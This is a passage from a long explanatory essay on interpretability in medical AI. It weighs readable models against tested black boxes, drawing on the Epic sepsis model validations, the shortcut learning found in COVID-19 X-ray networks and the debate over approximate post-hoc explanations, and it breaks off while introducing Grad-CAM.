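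Grote examines a prototype model for mammograms that Barnett and colleagues, including Rudin, published in 2021. Radiologists marked the edges of lumps in some of the training images, and the training penalised the network for using irrelevant parts of the picture. The model scored about 0.84 at telling cancers from harmless lumps, and radiologists scored 0.91. Grote could not tell how well an unrestricted network would have done on the same task, so this gap does not show whether making the model readable reduced its accuracy.

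Another design, BagNet, scores small patches of an image separately and adds up the results. Grote reports that it performed nearly as well as the best networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. BagNet's heat maps are faithful because the patch scores are part of the calculation.

In a concept-based model, a network first scores named medical findings, such as "irregular edge" or "calcium deposits", and a simple second stage uses only those scores to estimate the chance of cancer. If the radiologist thinks the edge is smooth, she can change that score and see the new estimate. However, specialists usually have to label the findings in the training images, and the model cannot use any helpful sign that is missing from their list.

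How much accuracy is lost by using a readable model is less certain for images than for tables. Grote thinks regression models and decision trees are unlikely to match deep networks where those networks perform very well, but also warns that laboratory scores can exaggerate how well a black box would work in practice. Many networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on text markers or the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote would rather have a model that works stably across hospitals than one that works very well in some and badly in others. Readable models would still have to be tested for that stability.

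### When a less accurate model might help more

The philosopher Alex John London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because patients' health would suffer wherever the simpler model was less accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a preference for accurate black boxes can be just as lethal. Patients benefit only when clinicians use a model's advice well, and clinicians may make better use of advice from a model they can read.

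For example, suppose 100 patients have cancers that a doctor would miss without help. A black box flags 90 of them and a readable model flags 85. If doctors act on 60% of the black box's flags, they find 54 of the cancers. They would find more with the readable model if they acted on at least 64% of its flags.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. People are more averse to an algorithm when they have seen it make a mistake or find it opaque. Some pathologists told researchers that they wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then judge themselves. A slightly less accurate tool might serve those pathologists well if they could see why it had picked an area.

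However, the example leaves out false alarms. If readability made doctors act on more flags, correct or not, they would also order more needless biopsies. The argument works only if readability increases their acceptance of correct advice more than of incorrect advice, and aversion research has not shown this. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard claim only that a less accurate readable model may do better in some cases. That claim is enough to refute a rule that accuracy always comes first, but not to choose between two particular models.

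### How readable models can mislead

The visible parts of a concept-based model can carry hidden information, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose the first stage scores "irregular edge" from 0 to 1. During training, it might learn to give 0.71 to irregular lumps photographed on one machine and 0.74 to those from another, if patients at the second machine's hospital have more cancer. The second stage can use the difference, but the radiologist sees only an irregular edge. Developers can reduce leakage by allowing only "yes" or "no" for each finding, though this also removes legitimate detail. Prototype networks have a related weakness, since the radiologist can see that the network treats two patches as similar but not what it compared. Grote therefore finds the line between built-in and post-hoc explanations blurry.

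Readers can also misread simple models. Suppose a decision tree first tests whether a patient is over 65 and then whether her blood pressure is low, but rates everyone with low blood pressure as high risk, whatever their age. A doctor who follows the path for a 70-year-old with low blood pressure will read "over 65 and low blood pressure" and may think that age contributed. *No silver bullet* shows that explanations read from a tree in this way can contain any number of unnecessary conditions. It recommends instead computing a correct explanation from which no condition can be removed, which software can do quickly for decision trees. The doctor would then again rely on a second program to explain the model, but its explanations would be exact.

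A directly readable model can also be too large for a doctor to read in full. The model that Caruana and colleagues built for hospital readmission had more than 4,000 terms. They showed the six largest contributions for each of three patients instead of examining the whole model in print. Every contribution was exact, but a doctor who reads six of them has seen only a small part of the model.

Correlated inputs can mislead even a careful reader of a small model. Urea and creatinine are waste products that both rise in the blood when the kidneys fail. If u and c are their levels on a common scale and the two always rise together, these formulas give the same predictions:

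- 0.6u
- 0.3u + 0.3c
- 0.9u − 0.3c

In the last formula, creatinine seems to protect the patient. All three formulas accurately describe what their models compute, yet a doctor would draw different conclusions from each. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing an input and refitting their model would change some of the remaining curves, and they warn against interpreting the curves as causal.

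Rudin sees an advantage in having many good models, because experts can choose one they find interpretable. But experts who choose whichever formula looks most sensible may be selecting only for plausibility. Her better reply is that a black box fitted to the same records has the same ambiguity, but it is hidden. In a readable model, developers can remove one of two overlapping inputs or forbid implausible curves. In the 2022 talk, for instance, Caruana corrected a curve in which the risk of death appeared to fall after age 100.

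### What comparison would settle the matter

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She also offers a weaker rule that would require organisations introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. These reports would show where a real accuracy gap exists. But a company has little reason to build a strong competitor to its own product, so an independent team would have to build the interpretable model.

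Testing the claim about how clinicians use the models would require a trial, since accuracy figures alone do not measure use. The trial would randomly assign clinicians to a readable model, a black box, or the same black box with a post-hoc explanation. Without the last group, researchers could not tell whether a benefit of the readable model came from its readability or from having any explanation at all. Researchers should build both models from the same records and with equal effort, and run the trial in hospitals that supplied none of those records.

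The researchers would need to count how often clinicians followed correct advice and overruled incorrect advice, and record what happened to the patients. They could add simulated cases with a known flaw, like the asthma pattern, to see which clinicians noticed it. If patients did at least as well with the readable model, a hospital would have little reason to accept the black box, but if they did worse, a ban on black boxes would harm them. The results might differ between sepsis scores and mammograms, so each would need its own trial.

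## The view that testing matters more than explanation

People have taken acetaminophen (paracetamol) for more than a century, and scientists still only partly understand how it works. Doctors prescribe it because randomised trials have shown that it relieves pain safely. Several writers want hospitals to judge medical AI in the same way, by how often a model is right and whether patients do better when clinicians use it. They think explanations of individual results add little to this evidence and can distract from it.

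### False hope and ersatz understanding

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) is a well-known statement of this view. Oakden-Rayner (2022) reprints it in *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*. The false hope in the title is that a doctor or patient can judge whether an AI decision is good by reading an explanation of it.

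Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam use as their main example a heat map on a chest X-ray that a network has labelled as pneumonia. The hottest area may contain cloudy lung, the border of the heart and a texture left by the X-ray machine. The doctor cannot tell which of these the network used, so she has to guess, and people tend to assume that it used what they would have used. They call this problem the interpretability gap. They add that an explanation of how a model behaved does not show whether that behaviour was justified. The explanation can also be wrong itself, and developers rarely measure how often it is.

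In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue, as Rudin does, that when a second algorithm imitates a black box, its reasons may differ from the black box's own. Users can then believe they understand the black box better when they do not, which the paper calls "ersatz understanding". It also warns that regulators who allowed only models that a simple algorithm can imitate well might exclude the most accurate ones for reading images or genetic data.

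Better explanation methods could reduce ersatz understanding, but the interpretability gap would remain even if every heat map were faithful. The gap is narrower for patient charts than for images. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that a pixel means nothing by itself, whereas a glucose level has a clear medical meaning. A doctor who learns that glucose drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense for her patient.

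*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a more recent position paper with nearly 50 authors, including Ghassemi, goes further. It argues that researchers should stop trying to win users' trust with post-hoc explanations. Instead, experts in each field would check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify the systems that pass. Clinicians would rely on that certification, while scientists continued to study how the models work. The paper does not object to interpretable models or to explanation tools that help developers find faults.

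Afroogh and colleagues argue, as Rudin does, that an explanation that fully matched a black box would make the black box unnecessary. They conclude that any other explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, but this overlooks explanations whose error rates researchers have measured. They also make the more practical point that explanations that imitate a black box tend to be least accurate for borderline patients, the patients doctors most want help with.

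### The comparison with drugs

Alex John London, the philosopher who warned of a "lethal prejudice" against complex models, makes the comparison with drugs in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). The justification that critics of black boxes want requires showing how a recommendation follows from the known causes of a disease and accepted principles of treatment. London argues that medicine often lacks this knowledge. In such cases, doctors' ability to verify a method's results can matter more than their ability to explain how it produces them.

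Plausible mechanisms have also misled doctors. In the 1980s, many gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats often precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, so a doctor who checked only for those would have seen nothing wrong.

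Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument a more general form, which they call computational reliabilism: a person may justifiably believe an algorithm's result if the algorithm is reliably correct, even if nobody can follow its steps. This view concerns only what to believe, and as the dialysis example showed, even a reliable forecast does not determine which treatment is right for a patient.

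Cinà and colleagues think the comparison with drugs is misguided. AI may be more like an X-ray machine than a pill, and hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines because someone has to know how the machine can fail. They add that doctors' ignorance of how some drugs work is a problem to solve and doesn't justify accepting the same ignorance about AI.

The comparison with drugs also sets a demanding standard for AI, because drug makers have to run trials before they can sell a new drug. Babic and colleagues note that most AI devices on the US market in 2021 only had to show substantial equivalence to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial. They want regulators to emphasize trials more, at least for riskier devices. They make an exception to their preference for testing over explanation when a system decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines. In that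 case they would require an interpretable model, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear rules that people can know in advance.

### What each kind of test can detect

| Test | What researchers do | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Run the model on patients from places or periods that its developers did not use | Accuracy that does not carry over to other patients |
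| Trial with patient outcomes | Randomly assign patients, wards or hospitals to care with or without the model | Whether using the model helps or harms patients |
| Subgroup results | Calculate error rates separately for different kinds of patient | Failures hidden by a good average |
| Monitoring after deployment | Keep comparing predictions with what happens to patients | Decline as patients, equipment or treatments change |

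Subgroup results can reveal serious faults in a model that looks almost perfect. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It scored 0.994 on the usual scale, where 1 is perfect, and radiologists scored 0.969. But the network made more errors on patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease, which deforms bone. On patients from another hospital, its balance between missed fractures and false alarms shifted significantly, so a hospital that kept the original alert threshold would not have got the performance it expected.

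### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the first Epic sepsis model before anyone outside the company had tested it thoroughly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined the model's record at the University of Michigan's hospitals, covering 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The model calculated a risk score every 15 minutes, and the researchers checked the scores against which patients developed sepsis.

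Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At a commonly used threshold, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18% of the total) and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. The model flagged only 183 septic patients whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time.

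Epic's sepsis model scored 0.63 on the usual scale, although Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team left out scores that came after clinicians had acted.

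*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and found an average score of 0.65, in line with Michigan's result. Results differed widely between hospitals. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

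The case supports testing, but it does not show that explanation would have been useless. Outsiders could have read this simple model if Epic had published it, and the antibiotic orders among its inputs might have made them suspect the problem years earlier. They would still have needed patient data to learn that it missed two-thirds of cases.

Epic's second version had a better test. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems after each had adopted it. The new model scored between 0.82 and 0.92. At every site it beat the old model, which kept running in the background. The researchers also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those they expected from how common sepsis was in each group.

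However, the same score meant different things in different health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the Michigan hospital had to set its alert threshold at 14, whereas Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. Each health system had tuned the model to its own records, whereas a drug tablet has the same contents in every hospital. A trial of such a model at one hospital is therefore weaker evidence about the next hospital than a drug trial is.

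Monitoring a sepsis model is hard because the model can affect the outcome used to judge it. The study counted patients as septic only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, and their organs had begun to fail. An alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, which makes the patient more likely to count as a case and the alert more likely to look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they found that sepsis rates did not change after the new model came into use, which suggests that the effect was small.

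### Accurate predictions and better outcomes

An accurate model may still make no difference to patients. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) describes a trial by Scott and colleagues that switched on a septic shock alert at different sites in random order. About 39% of patients received early treatment whether or not staff could see the alert, and the alert had no material effect on how soon patients got antibiotics or how many went into shock.

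Other alerts have done better. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reports a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which an alert appeared in the patient's record and notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital in the next four weeks rose from 22.5 to 24.1. The trial tested the prediction and the pharmacist's involvement together, so the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the prediction.

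The Swedish MASAI trial, with results published in 2025 and 2026, is a larger test of a diagnostic tool. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their screening mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of an AI system, whose score for each mammogram determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.0 without it, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group.

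A hospital deciding whether to buy this system would learn more from those results than from any explanation of how the network analyzes a mammogram. But the system also marked suspicious areas on the images, and the trial did not include a group that used the system's scores without its marks. The marks may have helped, made no difference, or caused a few errors that were outweighed by the benefits of the rest of the system.

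### How the COVID-19 models got through

In the first year of the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks to find out what such networks learn. Their first dataset contained 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken from scientific papers and websites, and more than 112,000 X-rays of other patients from a single US hospital. Anything that distinguished the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, also distinguished the COVID-19 patients from the rest. Researchers call such a clue a shortcut when a model uses it in place of signs of disease.

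The networks did well on X-rays held back from the same collection, but they lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. This external validation showed that something was wrong with the networks but didn't identify the problem.

To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues used explanation methods. Heat maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. A second method, which altered X-rays until they resembled those in the opposite group, frequently added or removed the same letters. To test whether the letters influenced the predictions, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient and one of another patient. The networks' predictions moved in the expected direction, while swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving a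 patient's collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

Heat maps were useful here because the researchers looked at many of them and then ran an experiment to check what the maps suggested. A doctor looking at one patient could not have done this. Some of the maps highlighted the lungs, and a doctor who saw one of these might have been reassured.

Testing at another hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. In both of the study's datasets, patient positioning differed in a similar way between the COVID-19 X-rays and the others, so a network could rely on positioning and still do well at the new site. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their evidence is a good reason to require developers to look for shortcuts with these methods, but it does not support showing heat maps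 to clinicians.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam also want developers, auditors and regulators to use explanations. They cite a skin cancer model whose heat maps showed that it was responding to the ink surgeons draw around suspicious moles. One such map might be a fluke, but an auditor who sees the same pattern across many images can conclude that the test data are flawed.

Auditors can also use the test models described in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), each built to detect one possible shortcut. If a model trained to recognise differences in sharpness can separate the COVID-19 X-rays from the others, a diagnostic network could also use sharpness. The method found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in one public dataset but not in three assembled by medical professionals. A heat map might well miss this kind of shortcut, because sharpness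 is a property of the whole image rather than of a particular location.

Cinà and colleagues argue that developers can use explanations to reject implausible models before a trial begins, so testing and explanation do not compete. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice. Trials can also miss rare harms. If a model fails badly for one patient in 5,000, a trial that uses it on 1,000 patients has only an 18% chance of including at least one such patient. And a trial may reveal a dangerous error, such as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia models, only by harming the people in it.

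### The patient in front of the doctor

Even when a model is well tested, the test results describe groups of patients, while a doctor has to treat one person. Suppose one in five sepsis alerts at her hospital is correct, and the latest is for a man who had surgery yesterday. Surgery itself can raise temperature, pulse and white cell count, so the alert may be much less reliable for him than for most patients.

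A model's measured performance also depends on what the researchers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Epic's second model scored 0.86 when the researchers judged it once for each hospital stay, but only 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. By the second measure, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. A doctor who has to respond to an alert immediately needs the second kind of figure.

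Supporters of testing can answer that she needs more specific test results. The hospital could tell her how often alerts are right for patients who have just had surgery. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi similarly said that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because of the patients in its training data. Some systems can give such a warning themselves. COMPOSER, for instance, can withhold a prediction when a patient's data look too unfamiliar.

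This answer works until the groups become too small. If the hospital has seen only 30 alerts for patients like this man and six were correct, the estimate is still 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 37%. Narrowing the group by his age and other illnesses would leave even fewer cases.

A list of reasons might help her. If the screen faithfully shows that the alert came from his temperature, pulse and white cell count, she may realise that the operation, which may not be in the model's data, could explain all three. Cinà and colleagues have this kind of use in mind when they defend explanations for individual patients. But surgery can also cause an infection, and she cannot tell from the list which explanation is right. She still has to examine him, and the same familiar reasons might instead convince her that the alert is correct.

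Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and see what the model predicts. The doctor could enter a normal temperature and see whether the alert disappears. The answer would come from the black box itself, so she would not have to rely on an approximation of it. However, she could try only a few changes and might choose unhelpful ones.

### Evidence that would show how far testing is enough

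Testing would be enough before deployment if it caught dangerous faults without help from explanations. Researchers could check this by planting known faults in some models, mixing them with sound ones, and asking teams of auditors to find the faults. Some teams would see only the results of external and subgroup tests, while others would also have explanation tools. The faults should include shortcuts that hold across hospitals and patterns like the asthma rule. The researchers would compare how many faults each team found and how many sound models it wrongly rejected.

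Hospitals and companies could also record how each serious fault in a deployed model was found and whether an earlier test could have caught it. Publishing these records would show which faults testing tends to miss outside the laboratory. Comparing validation scores with later trial results would show how often accurate models fail to help patients, and therefore which models need a trial.

The trial proposed for readable models would also test whether explanations help at the bedside, because it compares a black box alone with the same black box plus an explanation. If explanations made no difference or did harm, clinicians could do without them. If patients did better with explanations, supporters of testing would, by their own standard of evidence, have to recommend them.

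## The view that approximate explanations are still useful

Some philosophers accept that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the black box it describes, but still want doctors to have one. Hatherley and colleagues defended this position in February 2026 in the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal. They claim that approximate explanations can improve a user's functional understanding of a black box, make clinicians more accurate when they work with AI, and help them justify decisions that draw on AI.

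The first two claims concern how people perform, so experiments can refute them. The third depends partly on what counts as a good justification, which no experiment can settle, but it also assumes that the explanations are accurate enough to serve as evidence. Bjerring, one of the authors, had argued in earlier work with Busch that patients cannot make an informed decision if their doctor cannot explain the system's conclusion. The two positions are consistent only if an approximate explanation is good enough for an informed decision.

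### Predicting how the output would change

A doctor has functional understanding of a model if she can predict how its output would change when the patient's data change, even if she does not know how the model computes it. Suppose a black box gives a man a sepsis score of 40, and scores above 35 trigger an alert. His pulse is 120, and according to the explanation, every 10 beats add about 3 points. The doctor thinks pain has raised his pulse. She estimates that at a pulse of 90 his score would be about 31, too low for an alert, so she gives the alert less weight. If the black box would return 32 at that pulse, the explanation was accurate enough for this decision, even if the network does not calculate scores by adding points.

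Hatherley and colleagues think that a doctor who can make such predictions has some causal understanding of the system. She can better judge how much weight to give its outputs, and can explain her own reasoning to the patient.

This use works only if the explanation correctly identifies which inputs move the score. If the man's score came from the number of blood tests ordered, the black box would still return 40 at a pulse of 90, and the doctor would have discounted the alert for a bad reason. The argument therefore supports explanations that are roughly faithful, but not those that are only plausible.

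Hatherley and colleagues cite as evidence an experiment outside medicine. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) had 782 people predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 predict whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation. The others saw the inputs that mattered most overall, the contribution of each input to the model's prediction, similar past cases, or a change that would have altered the prediction. Questions at the end tested how well participants understood the model.

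Wang and Yin tested whether each kind of explanation improved understanding, made people aware of the model's uncertainty, and helped them trust the model appropriately. On the forest task, which participants knew less about, many of the explanations did none of these. On the reoffending task, contribution scores met more of these aims, but counterfactual explanations did not seem to help people trust the model appropriately. A longer version of the study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that contribution scores kept their advantage on familiar tasks when the model was more complex.

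Hatherley and colleagues describe the experiment as showing that post-hoc explanations improved people's ability to predict a model's outputs, but the results depended on the kind of explanation and on the task. Because doctors know medicine, their position may be closer to that of participants in the reoffending task, but only a test with clinicians could confirm this.

### From better predictions to better decisions

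Someone who can predict what a model will recommend may still be bad at deciding whether to follow it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared the two skills in experiments about nutrition. Some participants predicted the AI's recommendations from its explanations, and others made the decisions themselves with the AI's help. Results on the prediction task were a poor guide to results on the decision task. Evidence of functional understanding therefore does not yet show that clinicians will make better decisions.

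The same experiments lend some support to the claim about accuracy. Among the people making decisions, the 65 who saw explanations answered 74% of questions correctly, compared with 68% for the 19 who saw only recommendations. But the stakes were low, and the second group was small. Hatherley and colleagues rely mainly on an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists identified lung lesions more accurately with heat maps than with a black box alone. They claim only that explanations improve accuracy under some conditions, which they say researchers still have to identify.

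### Useful falsehoods

Rudin objects that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, but this would matter less if wrong models could still produce understanding. Hatherley and colleagues take this reply from Páez's *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), which draws on the role of idealisation in science. An idealised model simplifies or distorts its subject to make it easier to grasp. An engineer can use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although the theory is strictly false. A subway map changes the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, but it must include the right lines, stations and intersections.

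Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea that a model can be "true enough" for one purpose but not for another. A subway map is true enough for changing trains, but it may mislead a passenger who uses it to decide whether to walk. Likewise, a list of feature scores might be good enough for deciding which reading a doctor should check again, but not for choosing a drug.

The comparison is imperfect because a program that approximates a black box introduces distortions that nobody chose, and the doctor usually cannot tell where they are. The people who draw a subway map, by contrast, know the real network and choose what to distort, and physicists can calculate how far off Newton's theory is for a bridge. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, rejects Rudin's demand for strict fidelity because scientists have never required it of their models. But Sullivan also found that leading feature-importance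 methods and counterfactual explanations can fail to distort in the way that good idealisations do, though remedies may exist.

Páez wants an approximation to be as faithful to the black box as possible, easy for its intended users to understand, and presented with its limits fully disclosed. In the example of the man in pain, the screen might show that the figure of 3 points per 10 beats holds only for pulses between 80 and 130. Without such a range, the doctor does not know when to stop trusting her prediction.

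Hatherley and colleagues quote Páez in support of functional understanding, but Páez considers it "a different and more limited kind" of understanding and does not think researchers should aim for it. Someone who only changes inputs and watches outputs forms weak generalisations, which may fail when new patients differ from those in the training data. They also cannot say who is to blame for a harmful decision, because that requires knowing why the model went wrong. Páez prefers simplified models of how the black box works, such as a decision tree that imitates it, but the point about useful falsehoods doesn't depend on that preference. Functional understanding may be enough for a doctor deciding whether to recheck a pulse but not for someone investigating a death.

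### The comparison with human experts

A dermatologist may recognise a melanoma at a glance and then cite its ragged border, without knowing whether she responded to the border. People still rely on her explanation. Hatherley and colleagues see no reason to hold post-hoc explanations of AI to a higher standard, because human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) goes further and treats the gap between performance and explanation as a basic feature of expertise.

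*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) rejects this reasoning and asks researchers to aim for explanations that are faithful to how a model decides. A higher standard is at least feasible for software because developers can rerun a network thousands of times with altered inputs, which they can't do with a dermatologist.

The comparison also omits much of what makes a doctor's explanation useful, which is that she partly commits herself to the reasons she gives. If a surgeon declines to operate because a patient's kidneys are weak, and the kidneys then recover, the patient can expect her to reconsider. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in a note about a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money but is really worried about their own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject the proposal, but the manager would still reject it if money arrived, so the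 stated reason does not show what would change the decision. An unfaithful explanation of a risk score has the same defect, because a doctor may correct the problem given in the explanation and find that the score has not changed.

Colleagues can also ask a doctor whether she would still suspect sepsis if the patient had not had surgery yesterday, and she can answer with facts that are missing from the chart. She may rationalise again, but persistent questions sometimes expose this. A doctor cannot question a fixed list of feature scores in this way, and a screen that lets her change the inputs allows only a narrow version of such questioning.

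A model's track record may be easier to establish than a doctor's, because a hospital can test a model on thousands of patients, while few doctors know their own error rate. But those tests measure the accuracy of the model's predictions, so the program that produces the explanations needs to be tested separately.

Accountability is harder to provide. In *Putting explainable AI in context* (2022), Theunissen and Browning cite Helen Nissenbaum's observation that patients trust surgeons because of their long training, certification, peer oversight and professional codes. Software cannot lose a licence for giving false reasons, so some person or organisation has to answer for it. The philosopher Koskinen doubts that anyone can take proper responsibility for how an opaque system used in science works. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters disagrees, partly because human thinking is opaque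 too. Medicine offers some support for Peters. Doctors already act on blood tests whose chemistry they may not understand, because a laboratory checks its machines and answers for the results.

The comparison with experts shows that an explanation can be useful without reporting the exact process behind a judgement. But it is a reason for doctors to rely on a program's explanations as they would on a colleague's only if someone has tested those explanations and takes responsibility for them.

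### Institutional explanations

Hatherley and colleagues concede that a post-hoc explanation may be unable to justify a black box's output. But they think it can still help a doctor justify her own decision, especially alongside what Theunissen and Browning call an institutional explanation. An institutional explanation covers who built the system, what data they used, what they designed it to do, how they work with clinicians to catch bias and errors, and how often the system is audited.

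Theunissen and Browning describe a patient whose cancer was gone after a gruelling course of chemotherapy. Her doctors pressed her to have another round because a system predicted that it would significantly lower the chance of recurrence. She was weighing that benefit against how miserable the treatment was, but her doctors could not tell her how the system's developers had trained it, which cancers it predicted best, or when anyone had last evaluated it. With an institutional explanation, she would have known how far to trust the prediction and could have decided for herself whether the benefit was worth it.

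An accuracy score is hard to interpret without this background. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on well-lit, perfectly centred images. In real clinics, many images were dark, blurred or off centre, and the system often could not read them, which made extra work for nurses. An institutional explanation also goes out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an Epic model for predicting which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was defensible while doctors knew little about the disease, but that using the model without independent testing was no longer justified eight months later, when the virus and the patients had changed.

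They also apply the idea to the asthma rule, arguing that a list of influential factors would have named asthma and puzzled doctors, who needed to know that the model predicted deaths given the care each patient would usually receive. They are right about what the doctors needed, but the researchers first noticed the problem by reading a rule about asthma, and without that discovery nobody would have known to give the warning.

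The two kinds of explanation can help more together than separately. A list of reasons leaves the doctor unsure whether to believe the sepsis alert for the man who had surgery the day before. If she also knows that the developers gave the model no information about operations, she has a specific reason to doubt the alert.

Theunissen and Browning would put the institutional explanation first. They argue that post-hoc explanations become useful because clinicians already regard a system as reliable, and that some systems need no post-hoc explanation. Their proposal also depends on honest and competent institutions. Epic reported much better scores for its first sepsis model than the Michigan researchers found, so outsiders need to check a company's own account.

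Even a faithful explanation of a reliable model does not justify a claim about what is wrong with the patient. Oh and Jin (2026) make this argument about scientific uses of AI, including in medicine, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Researchers test reliability by comparing predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Even perfect results on both tests would not show whether the model's workings match those of the disease. With support from other evidence, an explanation can still suggest a hypothesis. If it attributed a patient's risk score to a falling platelet count, the doctor might order tests for a clotting disorder, and their results could then justify treatment.

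### No single cure

Hatherley and colleagues reject what they call the "silver bullet" thesis, the idea that the black-box problem is one problem with one solution. Explaining a whole model, explaining one output, and building a transparent model that performs equally well are different technical tasks. Krishnan's three problems are ethical rather than technical. If these problems are separate, explanations that fail to reveal bias may still be useful for other purposes.

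Supporters of approximate explanations can answer each failure by naming another purpose the explanation might serve. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses explanations altogether, but it also makes the defence hard to refute. Developers could avoid this problem by stating in advance what an explanation is for and testing it for that use.

*Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2025) is more sceptical, and concludes that post-hoc methods cannot currently overcome the problem of opacity. Some explanations may be useless, and others may influence clinicians in ways that make a system less helpful. The two papers are compatible, since an explanation that does not solve the problem may still reduce it, but *Data over dialogue* gives more weight to the risk of harm.

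The 2026 defence is conditional on hospitals introducing AI cautiously and in a way they can reverse, giving clinicians regular practice in using it, and monitoring its performance. Designers can also make users wait or record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. Hatherley and colleagues also suggest combining several explanations to reduce misleading ones, but this works only if the methods make different mistakes. If two methods fill a gap in the patient's chart with the same typical value, they may share the resulting error, and averaging their explanations will preserve it. Averaging can also hide a disagreement that would have warned a doctor who saw both explanations.

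## Whether heat maps and feature scores report what the model did

Approximate explanations are useful only if they are close enough to the model they describe. Researchers can partly check this for heat maps and feature scores, because the methods that produce them are published calculations. Grad-CAM is a standard method for heat maps on X-rays and scans, and LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for scoring the entries in a patient's chart.

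### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

A network that reads X-rays passes each picture through many layers. The last of these layers produces a stack of small grids, and each grid records where in the picture the network found some pattern. The network that Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained on chest X-rays turns a picture of 320 by 320 pixels into 1,024 grids of 10 by 10 squares. It then averages each grid and combines the averages into a score for each of 14 findings. To explain the score for pneumonia, Grad-CAM follows four steps:

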